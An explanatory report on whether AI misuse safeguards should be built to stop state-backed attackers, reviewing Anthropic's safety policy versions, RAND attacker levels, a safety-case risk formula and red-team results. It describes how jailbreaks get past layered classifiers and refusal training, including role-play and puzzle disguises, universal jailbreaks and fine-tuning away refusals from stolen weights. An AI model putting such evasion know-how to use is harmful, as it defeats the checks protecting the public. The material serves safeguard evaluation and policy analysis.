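# Whether AI misuse safeguards should be designed to withstand state-backed attackers

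## What are misuse safeguards, and who counts as a state-backed attacker?

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind develop large AI models and sell access to them to the public. The knowledge of chemistry, biology and programming that makes these models useful to researchers could also help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. The companies therefore use misuse safeguards, which are measures that stop or detect people using a model to cause harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to do harm against the developer's wishes. This definition excludes accidents and cases where the system itself goes wrong.

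Safeguards also restrict legitimate users. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, by Anderljung and Hazell of the research organization GovAI, calls this the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff": the more directly a measure limits what a model can do, the more harmless uses it tends to block. A developer therefore has to choose which attackers its safeguards must stop, which this report calls its attacker scope. Most developers try to stop individuals and groups with modest means, and leave government weapons and intelligence programs largely to security and intelligence agencies. Supporters of this approach argue that states gain little from a commercial model and could get past any safeguard anyway. Critics argue that states, or the skilled groups they sponsor, can do the most damage, so a judgment that a model is safe enough should take them into account.

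### One harmful request, layer by layer

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical developer with the safeguards they expect leading companies to use. Suppose a customer of this developer wants help with a difficult step in making a nerve agent.

The customer has to open an account and pass an identity check before sending any requests. An input classifier, a separate program that scores text for signs of harm, runs on every request. If the score is too high, the system rejects the request and logs it. Otherwise, the request reaches the model, which the developer has put through refusal training, typically further training on examples of declined requests or on pairs of answers with the harmless one marked as better. If the model answers anyway, an output classifier checks the question and answer together and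 can still block the reply.

The slower safeguards act on a customer's history of requests. After repeated suspicious requests, the developer suspends the account, then warns the user, and then bans the account. In the worst cases, a human reviewer reads the log and reports the user to the authorities. Besides logs of blocked requests, Shah and colleagues list manual audits and detectors that analyze the model's internal activity as ways to monitor for misuse. The developer also pays outsiders to report new ways around the safeguards, and updates the model and classifiers every 24 hours.

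*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, sorts misuse safeguards by function. System safeguards stop a person who has access to a model from getting harmful output, access safeguards stop a person from getting access at all, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working as new attacks appear. Trusted access, which gives vetted users a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets, is an access safeguard.

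Users get past the layers with jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing or disguising a request so that the model answers it. Some tell the model to play a character without rules, and others bury the question inside a mathematics puzzle. Refusal training is a weak barrier on its own. Shah and colleagues cite research suggesting that most of its effect comes from changing the first few words of the model's response, which may be why attackers can subvert it so easily. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work for most harmful questions in a domain. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak more strictly, as a method that rewrites any question so that the model answers as an unrestricted model would, and that takes trivial effort to apply.

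### Uplift and capability thresholds

Safeguards need to be stronger when the model would give attackers more help without them. Uplift is how much a model increases an attacker's chance of success, or the speed or scale of the attack, compared with what the attacker could do without the model. For example, a model that only repeats a textbook's contents gives no uplift to someone who already has the textbook.

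Researchers often measure uplift by giving one group a model and another group only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews two recent trials with different results. In one, novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with the internet alone. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, access to mid-2025 models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete the tasks, though it brought modest gains in partial progress. Both trials tested only novices, so neither measures uplift for trained scientists or government laboratories.

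A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Shah and colleagues set it at the point where a person with the model could do severe harm much more easily than with existing tools. The threshold therefore depends on the actor, because a model that greatly increases what an amateur can do may add very little for a professional.

Clymer and colleagues express the comparison as a formula. The risk in a given situation is

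R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where *a* is the expected number of attempts, *D* is the expected damage from each success, *f(t)* is the distribution of time that attackers invest in an attempt, and *p(t)* is the chance of success after time *t*. Uplift is then R with the safeguarded model on the market, minus R with no model.

Safeguards count in the calculation as time the attacker loses. In a hypothetical case, an attacker who needs answers to 100 questions and can use ten a day needs ten days with an unguarded model. If getting each answer past the safeguards takes another half day, the project takes sixty days, and some attackers will give up before then. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker might spend twenty days finding the method and then ask freely, finishing in thirty days. The next person to obtain the method loses almost no time.

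Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and it models only novices. Nearly every term would change for a government program. Such a program might make very few attempts, but it could spend years on each, start with a fair chance of success without any AI, and employ people to reduce the time it loses to safeguards.

### From novice to state program

Developers' safety policies are often vague about the attacker. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) reviewed twelve developers' policies and found labels such as "well-resourced" with no explanation of what they cover.

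The weakest attacker usually considered is the novice, whom Clymer and colleagues define as an individual with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A skilled individual also works alone but has professional training in a field such as microbiology or hacking. A terrorist group has more people and perhaps more money, and may include a scientist. An expert team is a group with trained specialists and moderate funds, with or without state support, so a terrorist group that recruits a few skilled chemists becomes an expert team.

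A state-backed attacker is either a state program or a state proxy. A state program is a weapons, intelligence or cyber organization that a government runs directly. A state proxy is a group or contractor outside government that acts with a government's money, tools, direction or protection.

In 2024, RAND, a US nonprofit research organization, published five levels of "operational capacity" (OC) as part of a study of how attackers might steal AI models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reuses them unchanged.

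| Level | People and time for one operation | Budget | Who operates at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Many hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Many individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorist organizations, industrial spies; also insiders |
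| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest |

The levels describe skill at hacking and spying, not skill in chemistry or biology. They also describe operations rather than organizations, so an intelligence officer who opens an ordinary account and asks a chatbot to polish an email is much closer to OC1 than to OC5. Proxies are especially hard to classify because their abilities depend so much on what the sponsor provides. RAND lists state-sponsored groups at OC4, but a militia that receives only cash and shelter may have no better hackers than a criminal gang.

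Secrecy widens the gap between states and other attackers. According to RAND, most advanced persistent threats (long-running intrusions, typically by states) continue for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. States also reuse their tools, so each additional attack costs them far less than developing one from scratch. A defender who considers only what one attack would cost an outsider will underestimate states.

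For safeguards on a commercial service, a state's ability to obtain accounts matters more than its budget. The identity check in the example above is meant to make it hard for a banned novice to return under a new name. But a state can issue genuine passports, register genuine companies, and lend both to a proxy. Reports to law enforcement are also much less effective if the user's own government is sponsoring the misuse.

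Stealing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, takes yet another set of abilities. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines. In its study, RAND rated many ways to steal weights and judged eight of them likely infeasible for attackers up to OC3 but likely feasible for those at OC4 or OC5.

### Three routes to a capable model

A state that wants a capable model can use a commercial service, openly or under a false identity. It can also steal the weights of a commercial model, train its own model, or download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to use.

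Misuse safeguards such as classifiers, monitoring and account bans run on the developer's servers, so they cover use of the commercial service but not a stolen or downloaded copy of the model. Refusal training is stored in the weights and remains in a copy, but anyone who holds the weights can remove it by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may not prevent misuse either. Chan and colleagues describe Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose developers had excluded viruses that infect humans. Other researchers fine-tuned it on data from 110 such viruses, and it gained a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity.

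For this reason, Shah and colleagues treat protecting the weights as a separate task, which they call security mitigation, and the AI Security Institute leaves model theft out of its principles for safeguards. The two protections don't have to target the same attacker. RAND pairs each OC level with a security level designed to thwart it. A developer could try to defend its weights against intelligence agencies while building safeguards on its public service to stop only amateurs.

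Neither protection applies to a model that a state trained itself. Anderljung and Hazell point out that a developer cannot undo the release of an open-weight model, even if severe harm starts to appear. Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed models by six months to a year. On that estimate, a state that lost access to every commercial service would fall behind by about that much, unless it could steal a closed model's weights or train something better than the open-weight models.

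### Whose uplift counts, and whose attacks must fail

Discussions of attacker scope often treat two questions as one. The first is whose uplift counts as dangerous, which determines where the capability threshold sits and what the developer tests the model for. The second is whose attempts to get past the safeguards must fail, which determines how strong the safeguards have to be and how skilled the red team (people the developer pays to attack its safeguards) must be.

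In their example, Clymer and colleagues count only the uplift that novices receive, and they require red-team members who are on average more competent than an individual novice, with comparable resources and good incentives. Using the novice as the reference point for both is consistent, but it works because they assume a single type of attacker with little skill of any kind.

A trained weapons chemist may never have tried to jailbreak a chatbot. A model that could troubleshoot her synthesis might give her substantial uplift, possibly more than it would give a novice who could not follow the advice. But she is an amateur at getting past safeguards, so a classifier that stops other amateurs will probably stop her too. A developer could therefore count her uplift as dangerous without building safeguards that withstand professional hackers. Zhang's list of attacker attributes covers this case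 because it separates technical sophistication from prior domain knowledge, alongside organization, infrastructure, money and time.

The separation holds only while the chemist works alone. Clymer and colleagues warn that people with no harmful purpose may find universal jailbreaks and share them. She could then copy the method without any jailbreaking skill of her own. If she works for a state program, her employer can hire someone to find a jailbreak.

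## Which attackers do developers say their safeguards must stop?

A developer can list the groups that its safeguards do or do not have to stop. It can also leave this implied, for instance by testing only whether a model helps untrained people. Readers often have to infer which attackers a developer means, because the policies that Zhang reviewed are vague about them.

Anthropic's treatment of state attackers has shifted across versions of its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and it publishes each version with a log of changes. Its public list of versions runs from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.3 in May 2026, and version 3.4 followed in July. When announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, though similar frameworks may be designed to stop different attackers.

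### Two thresholds in 2025, one of them for state programs

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) has two capability thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches one of them, CBRN-3, if it can significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to create or obtain such weapons and deploy them. The test compares what an attacker could achieve with full access to the model and with only the online resources of 2023. Anthropic assumes that the attacker has funding and up to a year, but starts without specialized expertise.

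A model that crosses the CBRN-3 threshold must meet both the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, which covers misuse, and the ASL-3 Security Standard, which covers theft of the model's weights.

Anthropic added CBRN-4, the state-program threshold, in version 2.1 in March 2025. A model reaches it if it can substantially uplift the CBRN development of "moderately resourced state programs (with relevant expert teams)", for example by designing novel weapons, substantially accelerating existing processes, or dramatically reducing technical barriers. Anthropic expected such a model to need ASL-4 deployment and security standards, which it planned to define later.

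The working definition of CBRN-4 focuses less on states than its headline suggests, and in practice the threshold measured uplift to expert teams, whether or not a government employed them. Anthropic would consider it crossed if a model could raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. A terrorist group that had recruited several young biologists would fit this definition. An established state program with senior weapons scientists would not, because it starts well above the entry-level skills that the definition assumes.

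CBRN-4 also did not require ASL-3 safeguards to stop a state. Before releasing a model under ASL-3, Anthropic had to run a follow-up assessment to confirm the model fell far enough short of CBRN-4. Anthropic therefore had to test for uplift to state programs straight away, but it did not need safeguards strong enough for a model that provided such uplift until it had one.

### The explicit exclusion concerns stolen weights

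Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists types of attackers only in its ASL-3 Security Standard. The standard is meant to protect against hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees, and state-sponsored programs that use broad, untargeted techniques.

Two groups of attackers are out of scope for Anthropic's safeguards. The first is state-sponsored programs that specifically target Anthropic, for example with a novel attack chain (a new sequence of steps for breaking in) or by compromising an insider. The second is about ten non-state actors that have state-level resources or backing and can build novel attack chains from zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the software's maker.

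Anthropic drew this line based more on attackers' techniques than on who employs them. A government hacking unit is in scope when it sends the same malicious email to thousands of companies, but not when it designs an intrusion specifically for Anthropic. Only the handful of state proxies with top-level hacking skills are excluded, so Anthropic's security should still stop a government-funded militia whose hackers have ordinary skills.

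Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect on May 14, 2025. Its one substantive change was to exclude more insiders from the attackers that safeguards must stop. Until then, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders, meaning employees who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Because this definition depends on access rather than skill, a skilled spy whose job offered neither kind of access would not count as "sophisticated".

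Anthropic activated the ASL-3 standards the same month, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) places nation-state attackers and "advanced persistent threat (APT)-level actors" out of scope "for ASL-3", but keeps "undifferentiated attacks from state-sponsored groups" in scope. The exclusion concerns theft of the model's weights, although its wording alone could also cover misuse. It appears in the chapter on the Security Standard, and the attack routes listed after it are ways of reaching the weights: infected laptops, compromised software suppliers, and office break-ins. The exclusion does not settle whether safeguards must stop a state from misusing the public service.

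### What Anthropic implies about misuse

The ASL-3 Deployment Standard requires safeguards that are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question", but it doesn't list the attackers they must stop. Red-teaming has to show that attackers with "realistic access levels and resources" are highly unlikely to consistently get information that greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophic harm, compared with other available tools.

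Those qualifications could exclude state programs without naming them. A developer may decide that an attacker with an intelligence agency's resources is not the realistic case to test, or that a program which already knows how to make a weapon gains nothing that "greatly increases" its ability. A stricter reader could argue that a state program is a realistic attacker and that some answers would help it a great deal.

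Elsewhere Anthropic comes closer to an explicit limit. The table of thresholds in version 2.2 describes the two ASL-3 standards together as protecting against "misuse and model-weight theft by non-state adversaries". In a web announcement, Anthropic also calls its ASL-3 deployment and security protections suitable against "sophisticated non-state attackers". Both sentences describe what the standards are for, but neither puts state misuse out of scope in the way that the Security Standard does for targeted state theft.

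They also describe a stronger attacker than the activation report's chapter on deployment, where Anthropic focuses on individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds. A terrorist group with two trained chemists, for example, is a sophisticated non-state attacker with more than a basic technical background. Looking back in February 2026, Anthropic described the deployment standard as primarily about attackers with "relatively modest resources and expertise", which supports the weaker description.

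Anthropic's choice of defenses also suggests a focus on less capable attackers. Its main aim was to limit the availability of highly effective universal jailbreaks, which its red-teaming had shown take experts considerable effort to find. This helps against a novice who has to wait for somebody else to publish a method, but much less against an organization that can employ the experts. The web announcement adds that the measures do not aim to stop jailbreaks that are not universal. Anthropic withheld details of the threat models it had prioritized to avoid encouraging attempts, so outsiders cannot check whether any of them includes a trained team.

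Anthropic's tests for dangerous capabilities also assumed an attacker with moderate resources. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic asked whether a model could reach a threshold with the help of "widely accessible" improvements made after training, defined as techniques available to a moderately resourced group without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. State programs may well have both. The same limit applied to the tests for CBRN-4, the state-program threshold, so Anthropic could have concluded that a model was safely below it without trying everything a state might do to improve the model.

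### What became of the state-program threshold

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.0 has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, and neither mentions a state program.

CB-1 covers non-novel weapons and keeps most of the wording of CBRN-3. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds to create or obtain, and to deploy, chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages".

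CB-2 covers novel weapons. In version 3.0, a model reached this threshold if it could significantly help threat actors, "for example, moderately resourced expert-backed teams", create or obtain and deploy weapons with the potential for damage far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

CB-2 appears to be the successor to the state-program threshold, since both use the phrase "moderately resourced" and refer to experts. Anthropic also carried over tests with "ASL-4" in their names as evidence about novel weapons, including a trial in which PhD-level experts tried to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. The expert-backed team in CB-2 is only an example, so a state program still counts among the actors whose uplift matters.

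But the new threshold is narrower in other ways. Under CBRN-4, a model that substantially accelerated a state's existing weapons work could count as dangerous even if the weapon was an old one. Under version 3.0, such a model might cross neither threshold, because CB-1 concerns people with basic backgrounds and CB-2 concerns novel weapons. The practical effect may be small for now, because Anthropic already runs classifiers on questions about known biological weapons, and they do not check whether the person asking is a novice. Under version 3.0, though, nobody has to measure how much a model would speed up a professional program that makes known agents.

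Radiological and nuclear weapons also disappeared from the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the first that the new policy requires, gives the reason that getting the materials for these weapons is a bigger obstacle than getting the knowledge. This makes sense for a small group that cannot get enriched uranium, but it is a weaker reason for a state that has the material or can produce it, and CBRN-4 had covered help to such states' nuclear programs. Anthropic says it is working with the US Department of Energy to make sure it models nuclear risks adequately.

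None of these thresholds concerns cyberattacks. In version 2.2, Anthropic listed cyber operations as a capability to keep investigating but set no threshold and named no attacker, and version 3.0's table of thresholds omits them. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits cyberattacks, and its threat-intelligence researchers monitor how attackers use its models, but neither the policy nor the monitoring defines which attackers the safeguards must withstand.

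### Company plans and industry recommendations

Version 3.0 also changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it cannot "unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following those recommendations. It promises to stay in line with them in some cases where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

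For CB-1, the recommendation differs little from Anthropic's own plans. It asks a developer to argue convincingly that neither its product nor a stolen copy of the model's weights would make a catastrophe caused by individuals or fairly small teams much more likely. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously.

For CB-2, Anthropic's recommendation is much more demanding than its own plan. Under the recommendation, safeguards should make it unlikely that "even well-resourced and -staffed threat actors" could reliably jailbreak the model. That description fits a state program, although Anthropic does not use the word "state". The company itself plans to apply protections "at least as strong as" those of ASL-3 to a wider set of uses, and to help policymakers detect and respond to the most worrying threats. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists ASL-3 protections as a minimum that Anthropic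 commits to regardless of what its competitors do. At CB-2, Anthropic could therefore extend a safeguard designed with novices in mind to more topics without having to make it stop stronger attackers.

To guard against stolen weights, Anthropic suggests security roughly at SL4, RAND's security level for stopping OC4 attackers. The exact level would depend on the strongest plausible attackers "not bound by a credible governance regime" that enforces the same recommendations. A rival government that had joined such a regime would therefore have less influence on the recommended level than one that had stayed outside it.

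State-backed users are named at only one threshold, for AI systems that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams. At that threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers show that their models would not make any users, "including those backed by top-tier states", much more likely to cause a catastrophe. This covers use of the product as well as theft, and is the clearest statement in any of these documents that misuse safeguards should withstand a state. However, it is a recommendation to the industry, and it applies to capabilities well beyond the help with weapons that CB-1 describes. Anthropic's own plans at that threshold include ambitious security research and an internal red team that is better at finding jailbreaks than all its bug-bounty participants combined.

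### The attackers in the February 2026 Risk Report

In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic names a different attacker for each kind of weapon. For known weapons, it considers individuals or groups with relatively modest resources who attempt mass murder, and it worries that a model could raise novices to the level of experts. It prioritizes biological agents that could cause a pandemic.

Anthropic expects these attackers to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It thinks they would most likely use a highly effective universal jailbreak that anyone can find by searching the internet for terms like "jailbreak". It calls it plausible, but less likely, that an attacker would find a private method without outside help. Anthropic lists eight variants of the threat. It redacted one and does not mention a state in the other seven.

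For novel weapons, Anthropic is concerned with "moderately well-resourced programs". It says international agreements prohibit such programs but there is credible evidence of secret ones, citing the US State Department's 2025 report on compliance with arms control treaties. Anthropic is in effect referring to governments, without saying so. It also reverses the usual order of concern by starting with well-resourced programs and saying it will consider smaller groups and individuals if models reach the level at which the threat becomes plausible.

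Yet in February 2026 there were no safeguards aimed specifically at that attacker. Anthropic judged that its most capable model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, was below the CB-2 threshold, and the only measure it listed against novel weapons was to keep monitoring capabilities. It had not extended its classifiers to all the uses that might matter for novel weapons.

Anthropic claims that most attackers would find it difficult to steal its model weights, "excluding sophisticated insiders and attackers with nation-state backing". This exception is broader than in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which excluded only the few most capable state-backed groups outside government. Read literally, the new wording excludes every state proxy, even a militia with ordinary hackers. Anthropic may only have meant to shorten the old wording, since it does not announce a change.

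Anthropic also does not treat every government as an attacker. It offers Claude Gov on the US government's Secret and Top Secret networks, and is willing to provide it there without the classifiers to any appropriately authorized user. The exclusion of states therefore mainly concerns governments that Anthropic has not vetted as customers.

### The May 2026 revision of the novel-weapons threshold

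Anthropic revised the CB-2 threshold in version 3.3 of its RSP, in May 2026, saying the change was meant to better track "the threat model of concern". ConductAtlas, a service that follows changes in companies' terms, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that Anthropic presented the revision as a clarification rather than a substantive change.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, a model reaches the threshold if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons. A well-resourced team would have to be able to use the model to design and deploy a new agent from end to end. Without the model, or with only the best models of 2023, that team would have needed to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic's example of a well-resourced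 team is a program with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top international programs.

The revision covers weapons whose consequences could be comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse, whereas version 3.0 required damage far beyond that of COVID-19. But the revision probably requires a larger contribution from the model. A model that made an expert team much faster, without filling in for the specialist the team lacked, could have met the February wording ("significantly help") but would not meet the new wording.

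The description of the team also affects which state programs the definition covers. A leading state program that already employs a world-class specialist would get little of what this definition counts as uplift. The definition better fits programs that have money and capable young scientists but lack that rare expert. They could belong to a less advanced state, a state proxy or a rich terrorist group. The 2025 working definition of CBRN-4 was close to this one, with its team of entry-level PhD biologists, but it also included a comparison with a state-backed bioweapons team.

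The table compares Anthropic's documents.

| Document and threshold | Whose uplift counts | Whose attacks must fail | Treatment of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2.2, CBRN-3 (May 2025) | People with basic technical backgrounds | Misuse: "realistic" attackers, elsewhere "non-state adversaries". Theft: most non-state groups and untargeted state attacks | Targeted theft by states explicitly out of scope; no such list for misuse |
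| Version 2.2, CBRN-4 (May 2025) | Moderately resourced state programs, in practice teams of entry-level PhD biologists | Left to the ASL-4 standards, which Anthropic had not yet written | Named in the threshold |
| Activation report (May 2025) | People with basic technical backgrounds | Misuse: mainly users of universal jailbreaks. Theft: attackers below nation-state level | Out of scope, in the chapter on theft |
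| Version 3.0, CB-1 (February 2026) | People with basic technical backgrounds | Individuals and relatively small teams | Not named |
| Version 3.0, CB-2 (February 2026) | Threat actors such as moderately resourced, expert-backed teams | Company plan: no attacker named. Industry recommendation: even well-resourced attackers | Not named at this threshold; named in the recommendation on automated research |
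| Risk Report (February 2026) | Known weapons: people with modest resources. Novel weapons: moderately well-resourced programs | Known weapons: individuals and small teams. Novel weapons: no dedicated safeguards yet | Secret weapons programs count for uplift; attackers with state backing excluded from the claim about theft |
| Version 3.4, CB-2 (July 2026) | A well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist | As in version 3.0 | As in version 3.0 |

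### Anthropic's stated reasons

Anthropic has given different reasons for these limits. It left targeted state attacks out of the Security Standard because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase those attackers' ability to do harm. It excluded more insiders because the danger at CBRN-3 comes from many people using an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause that than a theft is. It moved the most demanding safeguards into its industry recommendations because one company alone would probably find robustness against misuse by state-level actors "difficult or impossible" to achieve. It did not extend its classifiers to every use relevant to novel weapons because doing so could slow beneficial life sciences research.

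The reason for excluding states affects when the exclusion should end. If states are out of scope because a model gives them little help, the exclusion has to end once a model helps them a lot. Anthropic's 2025 policy worked this way, since a model that reached the CBRN-4 threshold would have triggered the ASL-4 standards. But if the reason is that no company can stop states alone, a more capable model makes the exclusion riskier without giving the company a new way to end it. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it had originally hoped governments would be helping with such safeguards by the time models became that capable, but that government action on AI safety had been slow.

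## How does leaving states out change a pass or fail verdict?

To decide whether safeguards are good enough to release a model, a developer compares the effort required to get past them with the effort an attacker is likely to make. Red-teaming measures the effort required. The attacker's likely effort depends on which attackers the developer considers, so the same test results can justify a pass against a novice but not against a government laboratory.

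Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) concludes that the safeguards Anthropic introduced in May 2025 meet the company's ASL-3 Deployment Standard.

### What counted as a pass

Anthropic did not set a numerical target because it saw no solid statistics on how likely AI is to help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. It interpreted the standard as requiring it to identify the most salient and likely ways AI could help individuals obtain and use such weapons, and to put significant obstacles in their way. It acknowledged that a stricter reader could demand protection against every path to harm, including unlikely ones that are much harder to guard against, but rejected that reading because the burden would be out of proportion to the benefits.

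This interpretation makes it easy to leave out state programs. In Clymer and colleagues' risk formula, a rare attack can still matter if it would do enough damage, but a developer that ranks paths mainly by likelihood may put such an attack near the bottom.

Anthropic's focus on universal jailbreaks also assumes a novice who needs help for weeks, since a trick that works only once is little use to such a person. But a team of chemists stuck on one step of a synthesis may need only three answers, and could get each with a different trick. Anthropic said its protection was weaker where a small amount of guidance is enough, and provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis. Its assumption about the attacker therefore influenced what the red team looked for.

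### The red-team results

Anthropic's main evidence came from a public challenge in which participants tried to get a model protected by an early version of the classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. A grader scored each answer against a list of details that an unguarded model would usually provide, such as a temperature or a starting material, and participants saw the results.

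Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight. Each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and they averaged 50 hours.

The work stayed slow even for people who had found a good method. Those who had answered seven questions needed at least three more hours for the last one, and the sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. The answers were also usually less detailed than an unguarded model's. On the sixth question, they averaged 6.0, compared with 9.6 for the unguarded model. Anthropic thinks much of this gap arose because participants moved on as soon as they had a passing score.

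In an earlier study, 405 invited red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak that produced answers about as detailed as an unguarded model's on most of the questions.

Both exercises tested earlier classifiers. The ones Anthropic put into production were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so they could be easier to beat. The release version blocked 98.3% of a set of successful attacks from earlier testing, compared with 93.1% for the previous system, but this doesn't measure how it would handle attacks nobody had tried yet. The 50-hour average covers only the four people who succeeded. The other 335 spent an unknown amount of time without finishing, so a typical participant would need far more than 50 hours per success, though a team of hand-picked specialists might need less.

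Anthropic also tested whether someone else's jailbreak helps a novice. It asked 24 people with science or engineering backgrounds, but no experience in biology, to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. One group had only the internet, another had a model without safeguards, and the third had the model with safeguards plus a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, while the group using the model without safeguards did significantly better.

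This is encouraging, but each group had only eight people, and Anthropic cautioned that other jailbreaks might degrade the answers less. The participants were also all novices, whereas a trained virologist might notice and correct a garbled step in a jailbroken answer.

### Turning red-team hours into a risk estimate

The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, gives a method for turning red-team hours into a pass or fail verdict. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their hypothetical developer uses three curves, all describing a novice with less than $30,000.

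The time-cost curve is *p(t)* in the risk formula, a novice's chance of success after a given time. The developer draws one curve for a world without the model and another for a world with an unguarded model. The willingness-to-pay distribution is *f(t)*, which describes how much time, rather than money, novices invest. Both rely heavily on expert judgment. The safeguard evasion cost curve comes from the red team and relates the time spent getting around the safeguards to the number of harmful requests that succeed.

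To combine them, the developer uses the evasion curve to stretch the time-cost curve:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here *r* is the number of requests the novice gets answered, *Q* is the number of requests the novice makes per day with an unguarded model, and *E(r)* is the time it takes to evade the safeguards for *r* requests. The novice reaches the same chance of success as without safeguards, but *E(r)* later. The developer then puts the stretched curve into the risk formula to calculate the uplift that remains with safeguards.

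In an invented example, a weapons project takes 30 days with an unguarded model and 80 days with safeguards, and everyone who finishes succeeds. If half of all novices would persist for 30 days but only one in twenty would persist for 80, the safeguards prevent 90% of the novices' successes. Employees of a state laboratory would persist for all 80 days because they are paid throughout. The same safeguards delay them by 50 days but prevent none of their successes.

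Clymer and colleagues are open about this dependence on the attacker. One of the main claims in their safety case is that the model can increase risk only by helping novices along one particular path. Several of their smaller assumptions also stop working if the attacker is a state:

- The developer buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls below what a novice might conceivably spend. A state could simply pay more.
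- Experts judge that a novice gains nothing from more than three successful requests a day. A team that divides up the work could use many more.
- No outsider seems both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. An intelligence agency might be both.

The deadline for fixing problems also depends on the attacker. The developer gives itself a month to respond when risk is rising. In the simulation that supports this choice, risk crosses the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appears, partly because novices need time to carry out their projects. An expert team that lacked only a few answers could get them within a day. Clymer and colleagues say a month would be too slow for harms that need only a few days of access, and they leave such threats to future work.

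Including a state program in this model does not automatically produce a failing verdict. If the program would almost certainly succeed without AI, its uplift is small even if it easily gets past the safeguards. A developer could therefore defend leaving states out by arguing that they have little to gain from AI, but it would need evidence for that claim, which red-team hours cannot provide.

### An illustration: 20 hours against 20,000

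One hypothetical attacker is a novice who gives up on finding a universal jailbreak after 20 hours. Another is a state-funded team of ten people who each work on it for 2,000 hours a year. Together they spend 20,000 hours a year, which is 400 times the 50-hour average that Anthropic reported. The 33-hour, 50-hour and 3,000-hour figures come from Anthropic's tests.

| Time needed to find one universal jailbreak | Novice with 20 hours | Team with 20,000 hours a year |
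|---|---|---|
| 33 hours (the fastest success) | Gives up too early | Enough time for about 600 |
| 50 hours (average of the four successes) | Gives up too early | Enough time for 400 |
| About 890 hours (including an assumed cost for failures) | About a 2% chance | Enough time for about 22 |
| Over 1,000 hours (consistent with no successes in 3,000 hours) | At most about a 2% chance | Up to 20, possibly none |

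The third row adds the time spent by the people who failed. If each of the other 335 participants gave up after ten hours, the whole group spent 3,550 hours and succeeded four times, or about 890 hours per success. The ten-hour figure is a guess, but the team would have plenty of time even if the true figure were several times higher.

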